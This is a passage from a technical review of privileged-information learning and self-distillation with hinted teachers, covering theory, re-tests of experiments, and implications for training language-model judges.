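The argument that this helps compares two upper bounds on the student's error. Let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the capacities of the student and the teacher, meaning how rich a set of functions each can represent. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that the student learns the true function alone at the slow rate $c_s/\sqrt n$, that the teacher learns it at the fast rate $c_t/n$, and that the student learns to copy the teacher at a rate $c_s/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. Each also has an approximation error $\varepsilon$ that no amount of data removes. The route through the teacher has the lower bound, up to constants, if

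$$\frac{c_s}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{c_t}{n}+\varepsilon_{l}+\varepsilon_t\;\le\;\frac{c_s}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon_s,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the student's error in imitating the teacher. This gives three conditions under which a teacher helps: it has a small capacity, its approximation error is below the student's, and $\alpha$ is above ½.

The last condition matters most. Suppose $c_s=10$, $c_t=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignore the approximation errors. The student alone has a bound of 0.1. With the teacher, the bound is 0.0102 if $\alpha=0.75$, but 0.1002 if $\alpha=0.5$, which is slightly worse than having no teacher. Lopez-Paz and colleagues do not prove that $\alpha$ exceeds ½. They believe it usually does, because a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label, and because a good teacher shows the student which examples to give up on.

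A teacher that sees only $z$ can also give the student the wrong target. A student that copies it perfectly learns $E\big[E[y|z]\,\big|\,x\big]$, which can differ from the conditional mean $E[y|x]$. If $z$ is independent of $x$, the student learns to predict the same number for every case. A teacher that sees both inputs avoids the problem, since $E\big[E[y|x,z]\,\big|\,x\big]=E[y|x]$. In *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of teacher on three public collections of search results. Teachers that saw both inputs improved the student's ranking score on all three, by 3.7% to 9.5%. Teachers that saw only $z$ lowered it on two, by 5.4% and 15.0%.

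### Re-tests of the original experiments

Provodin and colleagues accept that a teacher with $z$ usually predicts better, but dispute that this improves the student. In one of the original simulations, $x$ had 50 features and $z$ was the exact distance of each example from the true boundary. This setup favours distillation because $x$ determines $z$. With 200 training examples, distillation reached 95% accuracy and ordinary training 87%. When Provodin and colleagues added examples, ordinary training rose to 92% at 500, 94% at 1,000 and 95% at 2,000, at which point distillation no longer had an advantage.

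In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the teacher received images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student received the same images reduced to 7 by 7. The original runs stopped after 50 passes through the data, and with longer training the student's lead disappeared. The comparison had also left out the teacher's own 50 passes, which had to finish before the student could start. In a third experiment, on the forces in a robot arm's joints, the student improved as the teacher's outputs approached zero. A teacher that has learned nothing can output zero, so Provodin and colleagues attribute that gain to the experiment's set-up.

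They then ran new tests on four real datasets:

| Task | Ordinary training | Distillation | Teacher with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The first two rows show how reliably the model scores a positive case above a negative one, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The last two show accuracy. In the shopping data, $z$ recorded whether the user clicked on the item or put it in the basket. The teacher gained ten points from this, but none of the gain passed to the student.

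These results are evidence against distillation where data are plentiful. The last three datasets have roughly 90,000 to 900,000 records each, enough for a small network to learn most of what it can from $x$. The results are weaker evidence about an evaluator trained on 200 labels. Provodin and colleagues acknowledge a benefit in artificial examples with little data, and they don't claim to have shown that transfer is impossible.

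### Too much extra information

Even with few labels, the extra information can be so rich that learning to use it takes more data than it saves. Sharoni and Sabato study this in a simplified relative of SVM+ called Privileged ERM (for empirical risk minimisation). The learner picks a classifier $h$ and a function $\phi$ that reads $z$ and decides which training examples to ignore. It minimises

$$\sum_i \max\{\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne y_i],\ \phi(z_i)\},$$

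so an example costs 1 if the learner either misclassifies it or ignores it. Ignoring an example is therefore never cheaper than getting it wrong, and the ordinary learner's training error is never higher than this total. Any improvement in the guarantee has to come from needing fewer examples to trust the result.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a set of functions can assign every possible combination of labels. Dmitry Pechyony and Vapnik claimed in 2010 that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the VC dimensions of the two separate problems. Sharoni and Sabato disprove this with three points. Let $h$ produce any of the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and let $\phi$ produce any of 000, 001, 010 and 101. Neither set contains all four combinations on any two of the points, so each has a VC dimension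 of 1. But the maximum of the two functions can produce all eight patterns. For example, 011 comes from 001 and 010, and 111 comes from 110 and 001. The combined dimension is therefore 3 rather than 2, and repeating the construction on $d$ separate triplets gives $3d$ rather than $2d$.

Their worst case for $\phi$ uses $d^{*}$ possible values of $z$, where $d^{*}$ is the VC dimension of the functions available for $\phi$. The values are in pairs, with one member of each pair slightly more common than the other. To ignore as few cases as possible, $\phi$ should ignore the rarer member, but finding out which one is rarer takes repeated sampling. With fewer than about $d^{*}/(1280\,\varepsilon^2)$ examples, the share of cases that some $\phi$ ignores can be more than $\varepsilon$ higher in use than in the training sample.

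Sharoni and Sabato use such bounds to show that the guarantee can improve on ordinary training only if $d^{*}$ is at most about $2.25\,d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers. Above that limit, the one algorithm these bounds cover has no guarantee of a gain, though privileged information could still help in a particular application. They add that it could also make the computation easier, for example by identifying outliers that would distort training with the approximate losses used in practice.

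### Extra information that predicts too well

Yang and colleagues found that the most predictive feature available was not the best one to give the teacher. They used data from Amazon, where the task was to rank products by how likely a customer is to buy them. The scores below are relative to an ordinary model that sees only the search query and the product title.

| Extra input to the teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
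|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Every student beat the ordinary model, but the best teacher did not produce the best student. The difference between 1.082 and 1.073 is small, and the paper gives no error margins for it. But Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a controlled experiment, where the student first improved and then got worse as they made an artificial feature more predictive of the label. In the extreme case, where the feature $z$ is identical to the label $y$, the teacher reproduces every label, including the random noise, so its predictions add nothing to the labels.

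For linear models, Yang and colleagues derive the student's expected squared error in its weights. Apart from a small remainder, it is

$$\frac{d_x(\sigma^2+V-V_z)}{n-d_x-d_z-1}+\frac{d_x V_z}{n+m-d_x-1}.$$

$d_x$ and $d_z$ are the numbers of ordinary and privileged features, $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, $V$ is the variance in the labels due to everything missing from the student's inputs, and $V_z$ is the part of $V$ that the privileged features explain. There are $n$ labelled examples and $m$ unlabelled ones for which $z$ is available. When the privileged features explain more of the variance, that variance moves into the second term, where the teacher's predictions on the unlabelled examples help average it out. But each added feature gives the teacher another weight to estimate from the same $n$ labels, which shrinks the first denominator.

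The simulation used $\sigma=15$ and ten hidden features with weights 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. With these values, ten ordinary features, 30 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the formula gives an error of about 321 when there are no privileged features. The error falls to about 200 with the six strongest and rises to about 254 with all ten. The harm in this formula comes from the number of features rather than their predictive power, so the formula doesn't fully explain why one basket feature would do worse than one click feature.

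Provodin and colleagues object that the benefit depends on the unlabelled examples. They work out the case $m=0$ and find that the teacher slightly increases the error. For plain least squares, the teacher actually leaves the error unchanged, because its predictions are the projection of the labels onto $x$ and $z$ together, and regressing that projection on $x$ gives the same weights as regressing the labels on $x$.

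The unlabelled examples alone don't account for the ranking results. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, students gained 3.7% to 9.5% when their teachers had the privileged features, but at most 1.0% when trained on the same unlabelled data with teachers that lacked them. Only about 2% to 9% of searches in those collections had any positive label, and the extra information seems to have helped by letting the teacher make informed guesses about the rest.

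### Information about how a label went wrong

Some privileged information describes how a case was labelled rather than the case itself, such as which annotator gave the label and how long it took. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) argues that such information can "explain away" wrong labels. Its method, TRAM, uses a neural network with shared layers that read $x$ and two output heads, one of which also receives the privileged information $z$. During training, only the head that receives $z$ updates the shared layers. The other head makes the predictions in use. If $z$ accounts for the wrong labels, the shared layers don't have to distort what they learn about $x$ to fit those labels.

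Provodin and colleagues repeated the method's first demonstration, in which 30% of the labels came from an annotator who answered at random and $z$ recorded which ones. With enough training, TRAM and an ordinary network both learned the average label, $0.7\sin(2\pi x)$, instead of the true curve, $\sin(2\pi x)$, so neither had corrected for the random answers, which average to zero. TRAM learned faster, but it did equally well when the researchers replaced $z$ with zeros, so its speed came from the design of the network.

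Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, give stronger evidence in favour. They trained image classifiers on human labels of which only 35.4% were correct, and tested them on correct labels. Ordinary training reached 55.0% accuracy, and TRAM with data about the annotators as $z$ reached 64.9%. When $z$ was the label itself, TRAM fell to 38.3%, because the head with $z$ could copy the label and the shared layers learned little about the images. An artificial $z$ that marked which labels were wrong, and gave the label only for those, raised accuracy to 67.8%. The method was the same for all three versions of $z$, so the content of $z$ affected accuracy here.

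Yet part of the benefit doesn't depend on extra information. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a different random vector to $z$ for each image, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.8%. On another dataset, the annotator data had not improved accuracy (80.5% against 80.6% for ordinary training), but adding the random vectors raised it to 83.9%. The vectors contain no information about the images, but they give the network an easy way to memorise a wrong label without changing how it processes the image. Distillation doesn't provide this way to memorise labels, and with the same annotator data it reached only 45.4% on the first dataset.

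### Newer arguments that the information can help

Bokov and colleagues separate two questions in their PAC-Bayesian analysis: how much the extra information could be worth, and how much of that value remains once it is gone. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a weighted mixture of predictors, using its training error and how far its weights move from a set chosen in advance. Let $r(h)$ be the training error of predictor $h$, and let

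$$Z=E_{h}\big[e^{-\lambda r(h)}\big],$$

averaged over the weights chosen in advance, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training error counts. Let $Z^{*}$ be the same quantity for predictors that also see $z$. If $\log Z^{*}-\log Z$ is positive, keeping $z$ gives the tighter bound. The developer then has to remove $z$ by some fixed rule, such as averaging over its possible values, which may raise the training error by an amount $D$. The bound is still better than without privileged information if

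$$\log Z^{*}-\log Z>\lambda D.$$

For example, if the difference is 3 and $\lambda$ is 100, the condition holds when removing $z$ raises the error by 0.02 but not when the increase is 0.05. A developer can calculate all of this before training.

In a test with eight data points per training set, this measure correlated at 0.91 with the gain from privileged information. A classification test with 50 points gave a similar result. Both tests were tiny, and neither required changing the model to remove $z$, so they did not test the step that Provodin and colleagues doubt. The theory also compares bounds rather than actual errors.

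*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* reports gains on a larger scale. Its models learn from synthetic tables and then make predictions about new tables. During training they also receive an encoding of the program that generated each table. A small module learns to reconstruct the encoding from the table, and its output gradually replaces the true encoding. A model trained this way took 900 rounds of training to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1,500. At the end of training, it did about as well as a model that kept the true encoding, which suggests that the table itself contained much of the useful information in the encoding.

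The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. It assumes that a useful teacher exists, that some model without the extra information can match every useful teacher, and that the table leaves some doubt about the program behind it. It concludes that the best model with the information beats the best one without. But the model in that theorem still receives the information when it makes predictions, so the result does not apply to a model that has lost it. Under the paper's own definitions, the second assumption also contradicts the conclusion if the better-informed model itself counts as a useful teacher. The analysis of training speed assumes that the student copies the teacher faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues also assumed without proof.

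Extra information in training provably helps on some specially constructed problems, under standard assumptions about which calculations are hard. In *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers*, Bokov, Kohl and colleagues (2026) use a quantum computer to calculate extra features from each training input, without using any labels. They prove that no efficient learner on an ordinary computer can solve these problems without the features, but one that has them in training can, and it doesn't need them afterwards.

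An older example is finding cube roots modulo a large number $N$, which is believed to be hard for anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of $N$. With the factors, it takes only one exponentiation. For $N=55=5\times 11$, the cube root of $c$ is $c^{27}$ modulo 55, for every $c$ that shares no factor with 55. A learner that picks up the exponent 27 in training can use it on every later input. If $N$ changes from case to case, the exponent changes too, and the stored one is of no use. Each input already determines its answer, so the extra features here close a computation gap.

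### When a gain is still likely

Giving $z$ to the learner is most likely to help when labels are scarce and unlabelled cases with $z$ are plentiful. Suppose engineers have reviewed 300 coding attempts for quality, and the developer has test logs for another 50,000 that nobody has reviewed. A teacher that reads each transcript and a short summary of its log can label the rest, and the student can learn from those labels. If engineers had reviewed all 50,000, the logs would probably add little. The teacher should get a summary rather than the whole log because 300 reviews are too few for it to learn which of thousands of details matter.

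A record of the review process may help if many of the reviews are wrong, provided that it distinguishes the wrong reviews without also revealing the correct labels. In either case, the developer can credit the extra information with an improvement only if the method beats an ordinary evaluator given at least as much training as the method used in total, including the teacher's. The method must also do better with the real $z$ than with zeros or random numbers in its place.

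## Copying a better-informed teacher's verdicts and copying its reasoning

The evaluators described so far output a single number, so one that can't tell whether a proof is right can output 0.5, which is the conditional mean and the best score available to it. Many judges, however, are language models that write an analysis before giving a verdict, and a developer can train such a judge to imitate the analyses of a teacher that has the correct answer. If this judge is just as unsure about a proof, it still has to choose a next word, perhaps "correct" or "wrong", and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

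### The imitation gap

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents studied this problem first. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a corridor with positions numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only the positions next to its own. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there. The teacher never demonstrates this, because it never has to search.

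The teacher goes left in half of the training cases and right in the other half. The student cannot tell the two kinds of case apart until it sees an end of the corridor. Until then, the student that fits the examples best therefore goes left or right with equal probability at every step. With N = 4, it needs 9 steps on average to see an end, while a student that kept walking in one direction would need 3. With N = 100, the numbers are 9,801 and 99.

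Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a perfect imitator follows

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=E\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\,\big|\,o\big],$$

where $s$ is the full situation, $o$ is the part that the student observes, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. This is the conditional mean again, with the teacher's actions in place of labels. It does harm here because the best action under uncertainty is to look, and looking is never the best action for a teacher that already knows.

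*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an imitator scores badly because the expert it copies never needs to gather information. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, worth −100. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it never listens. An imitator without that knowledge opens a door at random and averages −45 points, while an agent that listens first gets 9 (ignoring the usual discount for later rewards).

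Further training with reinforcement learning may not repair this. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, one door gives 1 point but needs a code that the agent has to discover. Of three unlocked doors, one gives 2 points and the others subtract 2 points each. The teacher knows the good door and opens it. The imitator can't tell which one that is, so it picks among the three at random and averages −2/3 points. Reinforcement learning then works less well from this starting point than from scratch, because the agent has to learn to stop opening the unlocked doors before it can discover the code.

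The same thing could happen to a judge, although these examples don't involve one. Suppose a teacher with an answer key reviews a solution that ends in 41, and the key has 42. The teacher can write that the answer is wrong without redoing any steps. A judge without the key would have to redo them, just as the agent has to listen at the doors, but none of its training examples shows this. If half of the solutions are wrong and nothing on the surface distinguishes them, the judge learns to write "correct" half the time and is right half the time, even if it could have found most of the errors by recalculating.

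### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Most of the evidence on language models comes from on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student start as the same model. The student writes a response to a problem. The teacher has a hint in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns on text it wrote itself.

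Let $h$ be the problem and the response so far, $u$ the hint and $a$ the next token. The teacher's probabilities are $q(a|h,u)$ and the student's are $\pi(a|h)$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, and Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, both prove that it splits into two parts:

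$$E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big]=I(a;u\,|\,h)+E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)\big],\qquad \bar q(a|h)=E\big[q(a|h,u)\,\big|\,h\big].$$

The proof writes $\log(q/\pi)$ as $\log(q/\bar q)+\log(\bar q/\pi)$ and averages over the hints, which turns $q$ into $\bar q$ in the second term. The first term is the mutual information between the hint and the teacher's next token, and no change to the student can reduce it because it doesn't contain $\pi$. The second term is the student's distance from the averaged teacher $\bar q$.

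For example, suppose a teacher gives the verdict "correct" with probability 0.9 when the hint supports the solution and 0.1 when it doesn't, and that each case occurs half the time. The averaged teacher gives "correct" with probability 0.5, and the first term is 0.53 bits. A student that gives "correct" with probability 0.7 has a loss of 0.66 bits. Training can remove 0.13 bits of this loss by moving the student to 0.5, but the other 0.53 bits remain.

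Yang, Qin and colleagues observed such a floor. With the hinted teacher, the divergence between teacher and student fell slightly for a few steps and then levelled off close to where it had started. With a separate, stronger teacher that saw the same prompt as the student, the divergence fell steadily during training.

For mathematics, the claim that no student can remove the first term needs a qualification. If the hint is only the answer, the first term is strictly zero, and the student's difficulty is in computing the answer. Yang, Qin and colleagues reply that a problem has many valid worked solutions and the student can't know which one the teacher was given. This is true of a solution's steps and wording, but a more capable student could work out the final answer.

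Some versions of the method measure the divergence in the other direction, from the student to the teacher. According to *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the student then approaches the geometric mean of the hinted teachers, which favours tokens that no teacher rules out. Suppose one teacher gives "correct" 98%, "wrong" 1% and "let me check" 1%, and another swaps the first two figures. "Let me check" gets 1% under the ordinary average and 4.8% under the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Checking becomes more likely, but the student still guesses about 95% of the time.

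### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time without improving its student. In their construction, a response is a string of $T$ binary digits, and a verifier accepts it only if all the digits are the same. The student chooses each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability $2/2^T=2^{1-T}$, or 1 in 512 for ten digits.

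The teacher's hint is the student's own finished response. The teacher copies the last digit of the hint to every position, so the digits in its own responses all match. During training, however, the teacher is applied to the student's text, where the last digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the earlier digits. Averaged over the possible hints given those earlier digits, the teacher therefore assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every position. The student already does the same, so training changes nothing. The loss is one bit per position, all of it mutual information.

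The task is easy without the hint, because a student could write its first digit at random, repeat it, and always succeed. Training on responses written by the teacher would teach the student to do this, since every digit in them equals the one before. Feng and colleagues don't make this last point, but it follows from the construction. Training on the teacher's own text isn't safe in general, though. In the corridor, a student that copied the expert's walks would learn to pick a direction and keep going. Half the time it would reach the wrong end, with no example of what to do there.

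Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which teaching does help. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the probability that the student succeeds if the next token is $a$ and the student continues on its own. Moving from the student's current probabilities $p$ to the averaged teacher changes the expected success by

$$g(h)=\sum_a\big(\bar q(a|h)-p(a|h)\big)\,Q(h,a).$$

A small step towards the averaged teacher improves the student if this quantity is positive on average over the student's own text. Correcting a sign error can meet this condition, because the student can continue from the corrected line. If the teacher jumps to a conclusion that only the hint supports, the student may be unable to continue from there.

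Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found a similar contrast on real mathematics. Their model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems at least once in eight attempts. It solved 95.9% with a full solution in its prompt and 99.4% with a plan of the solution. They then trained students with these hinted teachers and tested them without hints on AIME 2025, an American competition. Without this training, the model scored 66%. Students of both teachers scored 56%, and students of a teacher given a list of subproblems scored 63%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 63% and 66% is about one problem.

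### Lost accuracy in models that reason at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used 15,000 mathematics problems and put a full worked solution in the teacher's prompt. All five models got worse when tested on three competitions of 30 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, and OLMo-7B fell least, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

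Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separate the effect of the solution from the effect of distillation:

| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger teacher improved the student only when the teacher was not given the solution. The cut-off on training responses does not explain this difference. Kaur and colleagues cut off responses at 4,096 tokens in training and allowed 38,912 in the tests, which might have made the students worse at long reasoning, but the cut-off was the same in the run where the student improved.

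The damage depended on how long the models' responses could be. With limits of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the trained students did as well as the original models or better. They fell behind at the longest limits, where their responses were much shorter than the original models'. A hint that contained only the final answer shortened the students' responses less and did less harm than a full solution.

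Kaur and colleagues then looked at words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. In one response that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution rated a "but" about 330,000 times less likely than the student did. Before training, the student wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. After training with the larger teacher, the rate was 3.79 if the teacher didn't have the solution and 2.54 if it did. This is similar to the corridor example, in which a teacher that sees the goal never turns round.

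Lost self-correction may not be the cause of the lower scores, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured the same pressure against such words in short direct answers and in long reasoning. Training on the short answers improved the student, but training on the long reasoning made it worse. When they relaxed the loss at those words, the student's use of them barely changed.

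Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, had more success by changing the teacher's internal activations to make it more likely to reconsider and less likely to mention the solution. Their students scored higher than students of an unaltered teacher and again reconsidered as often as the original model. Because the method changes both behaviours at once, the improvement can't be attributed to self-correction alone.

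### References to a solution the student never saw

Some trained students write as if the hint were still in their prompt. Yang, Qin and colleagues print a response in which the student, given no reference solution, assumes a sample size because the "reference solution" uses nine values. It later questions its calculation because that solution supposedly gives "No". Du and colleagues also found students citing "the given solution" during tests.

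Yang, Qin and colleagues attribute this to noise in training. Each example pulls the student towards how the teacher behaves when given that example's hint. These pulls cancel on average but don't shrink during training, and the researchers argue that they accumulate until the model's weights link problems to their solutions. The timing fits this account, since references to the unseen solution increased throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined.

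A simpler explanation is that the student learns to match the average of the hinted teachers. Suppose every hinted teacher, whatever its hint, has a 2% chance of starting a sentence with "According to the reference solution". The average is also 2%, so a perfect student learns to use the phrase at the same rate. What follows the phrase differs from problem to problem, so the student can only guess it. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) makes a similar argument and gives an example with a music app. A model with an instruction in its prompt fetched the recommended songs, counted how often each artist appeared and submitted the most frequent one. The student trained to match it also finished confidently in two turns, but it chose the wrong function of the app and skipped the counting.

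Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, counted how often students state an unsupported answer and then build a derivation around it. Across five model sizes, the rate rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 responses, while average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. These responses are far too rare to account for the drop in accuracy, so they are better read as a sign of a wider change.

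To test whether the difference in information was responsible, Wu and colleagues also let the student read the full response it was predicting during training. Compared with the plain method, this cut unsupported claims late in training by 45% and raised accuracy by 6.2 points, to about where it was before training. The change seems to have prevented harm more than it taught the student anything, perhaps because the student in use, which doesn't see the extra text, now learned only indirectly through shared weights.

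The teacher's advice can contain many references to its private information. Du and colleagues gave a teacher a private diagram of the solution's steps and looked at the tokens where it disagreed most with the student. They let the teacher write up to 16 tokens from each of these points. In these continuations, they counted 507 explicit mentions of the diagram and 64 signs of a correction.

### Hints for one problem and rules for every problem

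Zhu and colleagues tested self-distillation with different kinds of hints in the same study. It failed on mathematics, where the hint was the answer to the problem, but worked when the hint was a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that applies to every conversation. The student then followed the instructions without seeing them, with no loss of accuracy. The method also taught a conversational style faster than two common reinforcement-learning methods given the same number of sampled responses.

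This fits the earlier distinction between a shared rule and a fact about one case. When every teacher has the same system prompt, the averaged teacher is identical to each individual teacher, and the mutual-information term is zero. But problem-specific hints are not the only possible cause of failure in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also had a larger teacher finish responses that a student had begun. The teacher answered 62.1% of a set of science questions correctly by itself, but only 46.0% when continuing the student's text. A teacher can therefore give poor advice just because it is continuing a student's unfinished attempt.

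### Whether the teacher's signal falls on the errors

For judges, the most relevant experiment tests whether a teacher model with the solution in its prompt reacts to mistakes at all. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) collected wrong responses by three models to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. A grader model quoted the sentences that contained errors, and the researchers kept a quotation only if GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both accepted it. The researchers then measured how much the correct solution changed the teacher's token probabilities at each point in a response. They compared this with the effect of a solution to a different problem, since any solution in the prompt shifts the probabilities somewhat.

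With the correct solution in the prompt, the teacher's reaction just after the first error differed from its reaction after sound sentences in the same response by an average of −0.17 to +0.21 standard deviations, depending on the model and task. The teacher barely reacted to errors, and sometimes it reacted less to them than to sound sentences. The signal also failed to separate right responses from wrong ones overall. In all twelve comparisons between right and wrong responses to the same problem, the uncertainty range for the AUROC included 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

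The teacher had the information it needed, but it never compared the response with the solution step by step. When Maniparambil and colleagues asked models to write a critique given the same solution, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong responses. Qwen3-1.7B, criticising its own work, did so in 18% to 21%. Some quotes would probably fall that close to an error by chance, so Qwen3-1.7B's result is weak. When the teacher's prompt contained GPT-5.2's critique instead of the solution, its reaction at the errors rose to between 0.63 and 1.20 standard deviations.

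*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* reports a similar result for programming. The token where the hinted teacher and the student disagreed most was in comments, documentation or other text unrelated to the program's logic in 45% to 71% of cases. It was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested whether a developer can tell in advance which hints will be useful. They made 16 kinds of hints for agents in simulated household tasks, everyday apps and customer service. They trained three students and compared the results with three measurements taken beforehand.

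| Measurement before training | Correlation with the student's later performance, in nine settings |
|---|---|
| How much the hint raises the teacher's own success | −0.56 to 0.96 |
| How far the hint shifts the teacher's probabilities | Positive in eight (0.65 to 0.95), −0.84 in one |
| How much more the hint suppresses the student's errors than comparable steps | 0.10 to 0.94 |

The teacher's own success was the least reliable measurement, though it is the obvious one to check. In the household tasks, the teacher could copy the last action of the example in its prompt without doing the steps before it. In customer service, it could read the answer from the hint without making the required changes to the database. The third measurement was positive in every setting, but a correlation of 0.10 means little with so few kinds of hints.

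A large shift in the teacher's probabilities can also do harm. In a video-editing task described in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent scored 0.284 before training and 0.277 after training with reference answers as hints. Suggestions for each turn moved the teacher's probabilities about 15 times as far from the student's, and training with them lowered the score to 0.044.

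### Where the method gains, and how much the hint contributes

Hinted teachers have produced clear gains in tasks where the student can use tools. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used records of a stronger model's actions, without its reasoning, as hints for customer service and travel planning tasks. One method trains a single model with and without the hints at the same time and penalises differences between the two versions. The other trains the student on its own task rewards while also pulling it towards the hinted teacher. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both methods outperformed the usual procedure of imitating the stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning.

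Two features of these tasks may explain the difference from mathematics, although Penaloza and colleagues don't test this. First, the student can learn from a hint how to find missing information. For example, a hint might show that the stronger model looked up a customer's number by email address, and the student can make the same query. Second, the task reward discourages behaviour that only works with the hint. Zou and colleagues likewise found that combining their best hints with task rewards outperformed task rewards alone.

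The gains extend to mathematics, where Feng and colleagues trained the teacher as well as the student. On correct responses, they kept the teacher close to the student. On failed ones, they rewarded it for reaching a correct answer and penalised it for straying from what the student would write. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 38.6% to 48.4% on the three competitions that Kaur and colleagues used. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% with this method, only slightly more than the 47.7% it scored with the plain one.

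Plain self-distillation also helped in that study, raising Qwen3-1.7B to 42.8%, whereas the same model fell to 30.8% in Kaur and colleagues' study. The two teams used different loss functions. Feng and colleagues also capped the influence of any single token and stopped after 100 updates, while Kaur and colleagues trained for about 230. Results from Yang, Qin and colleagues suggest that stopping early matters, but no experiment has isolated the cause of the difference.

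Zhang and colleagues asked how much of such a gain comes from the hint. They wrote six versions of a hint for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning. All six gave the same answer. Their control was a teacher without any hint. It could still differ from the student, because it ran in the model's reasoning mode while the student answered directly. The tests allowed the student to reason. These are the gains for Qwen3-1.7B on new problems of the same kind:

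| Teacher's hint | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 2.41 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 |
| Complete reasoning | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain remained without a hint, and a wrong answer worked nearly as well as no hint. The polished solution's 1.30-point advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six hints. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, complete reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model. Other studies reviewed in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found gains that remained when the solution was removed or replaced.

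The content of the hint affects how well the teacher does. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, a teacher given the solution rescued 77% of the attempts that a student had started badly, while the student itself rescued 37%. An empty hint gave the teacher no advantage, and with an unrelated hint it rescued 32%. Zhang and colleagues' students gained little from this kind of advantage, and most of that gain came from the contrast between a model that reasons and one that answers directly, which a developer can set up without privileged information.

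### From students that solve problems to judges

Almost all of these students solve problems or operate tools. Maniparambil and colleagues came closest to studying judges, but they measured a teacher's signal and did not train a judge. The split of the loss applies equally to judges, because it holds for any text that a model learns to write. References to an unseen solution could well appear in critiques too, and would be more misleading there, since a reader may take "this contradicts the reference answer" as evidence. The accuracy losses might not occur in a judge that writes a few hundred words, because Kaur and colleagues found them only when models reasoned at great length.

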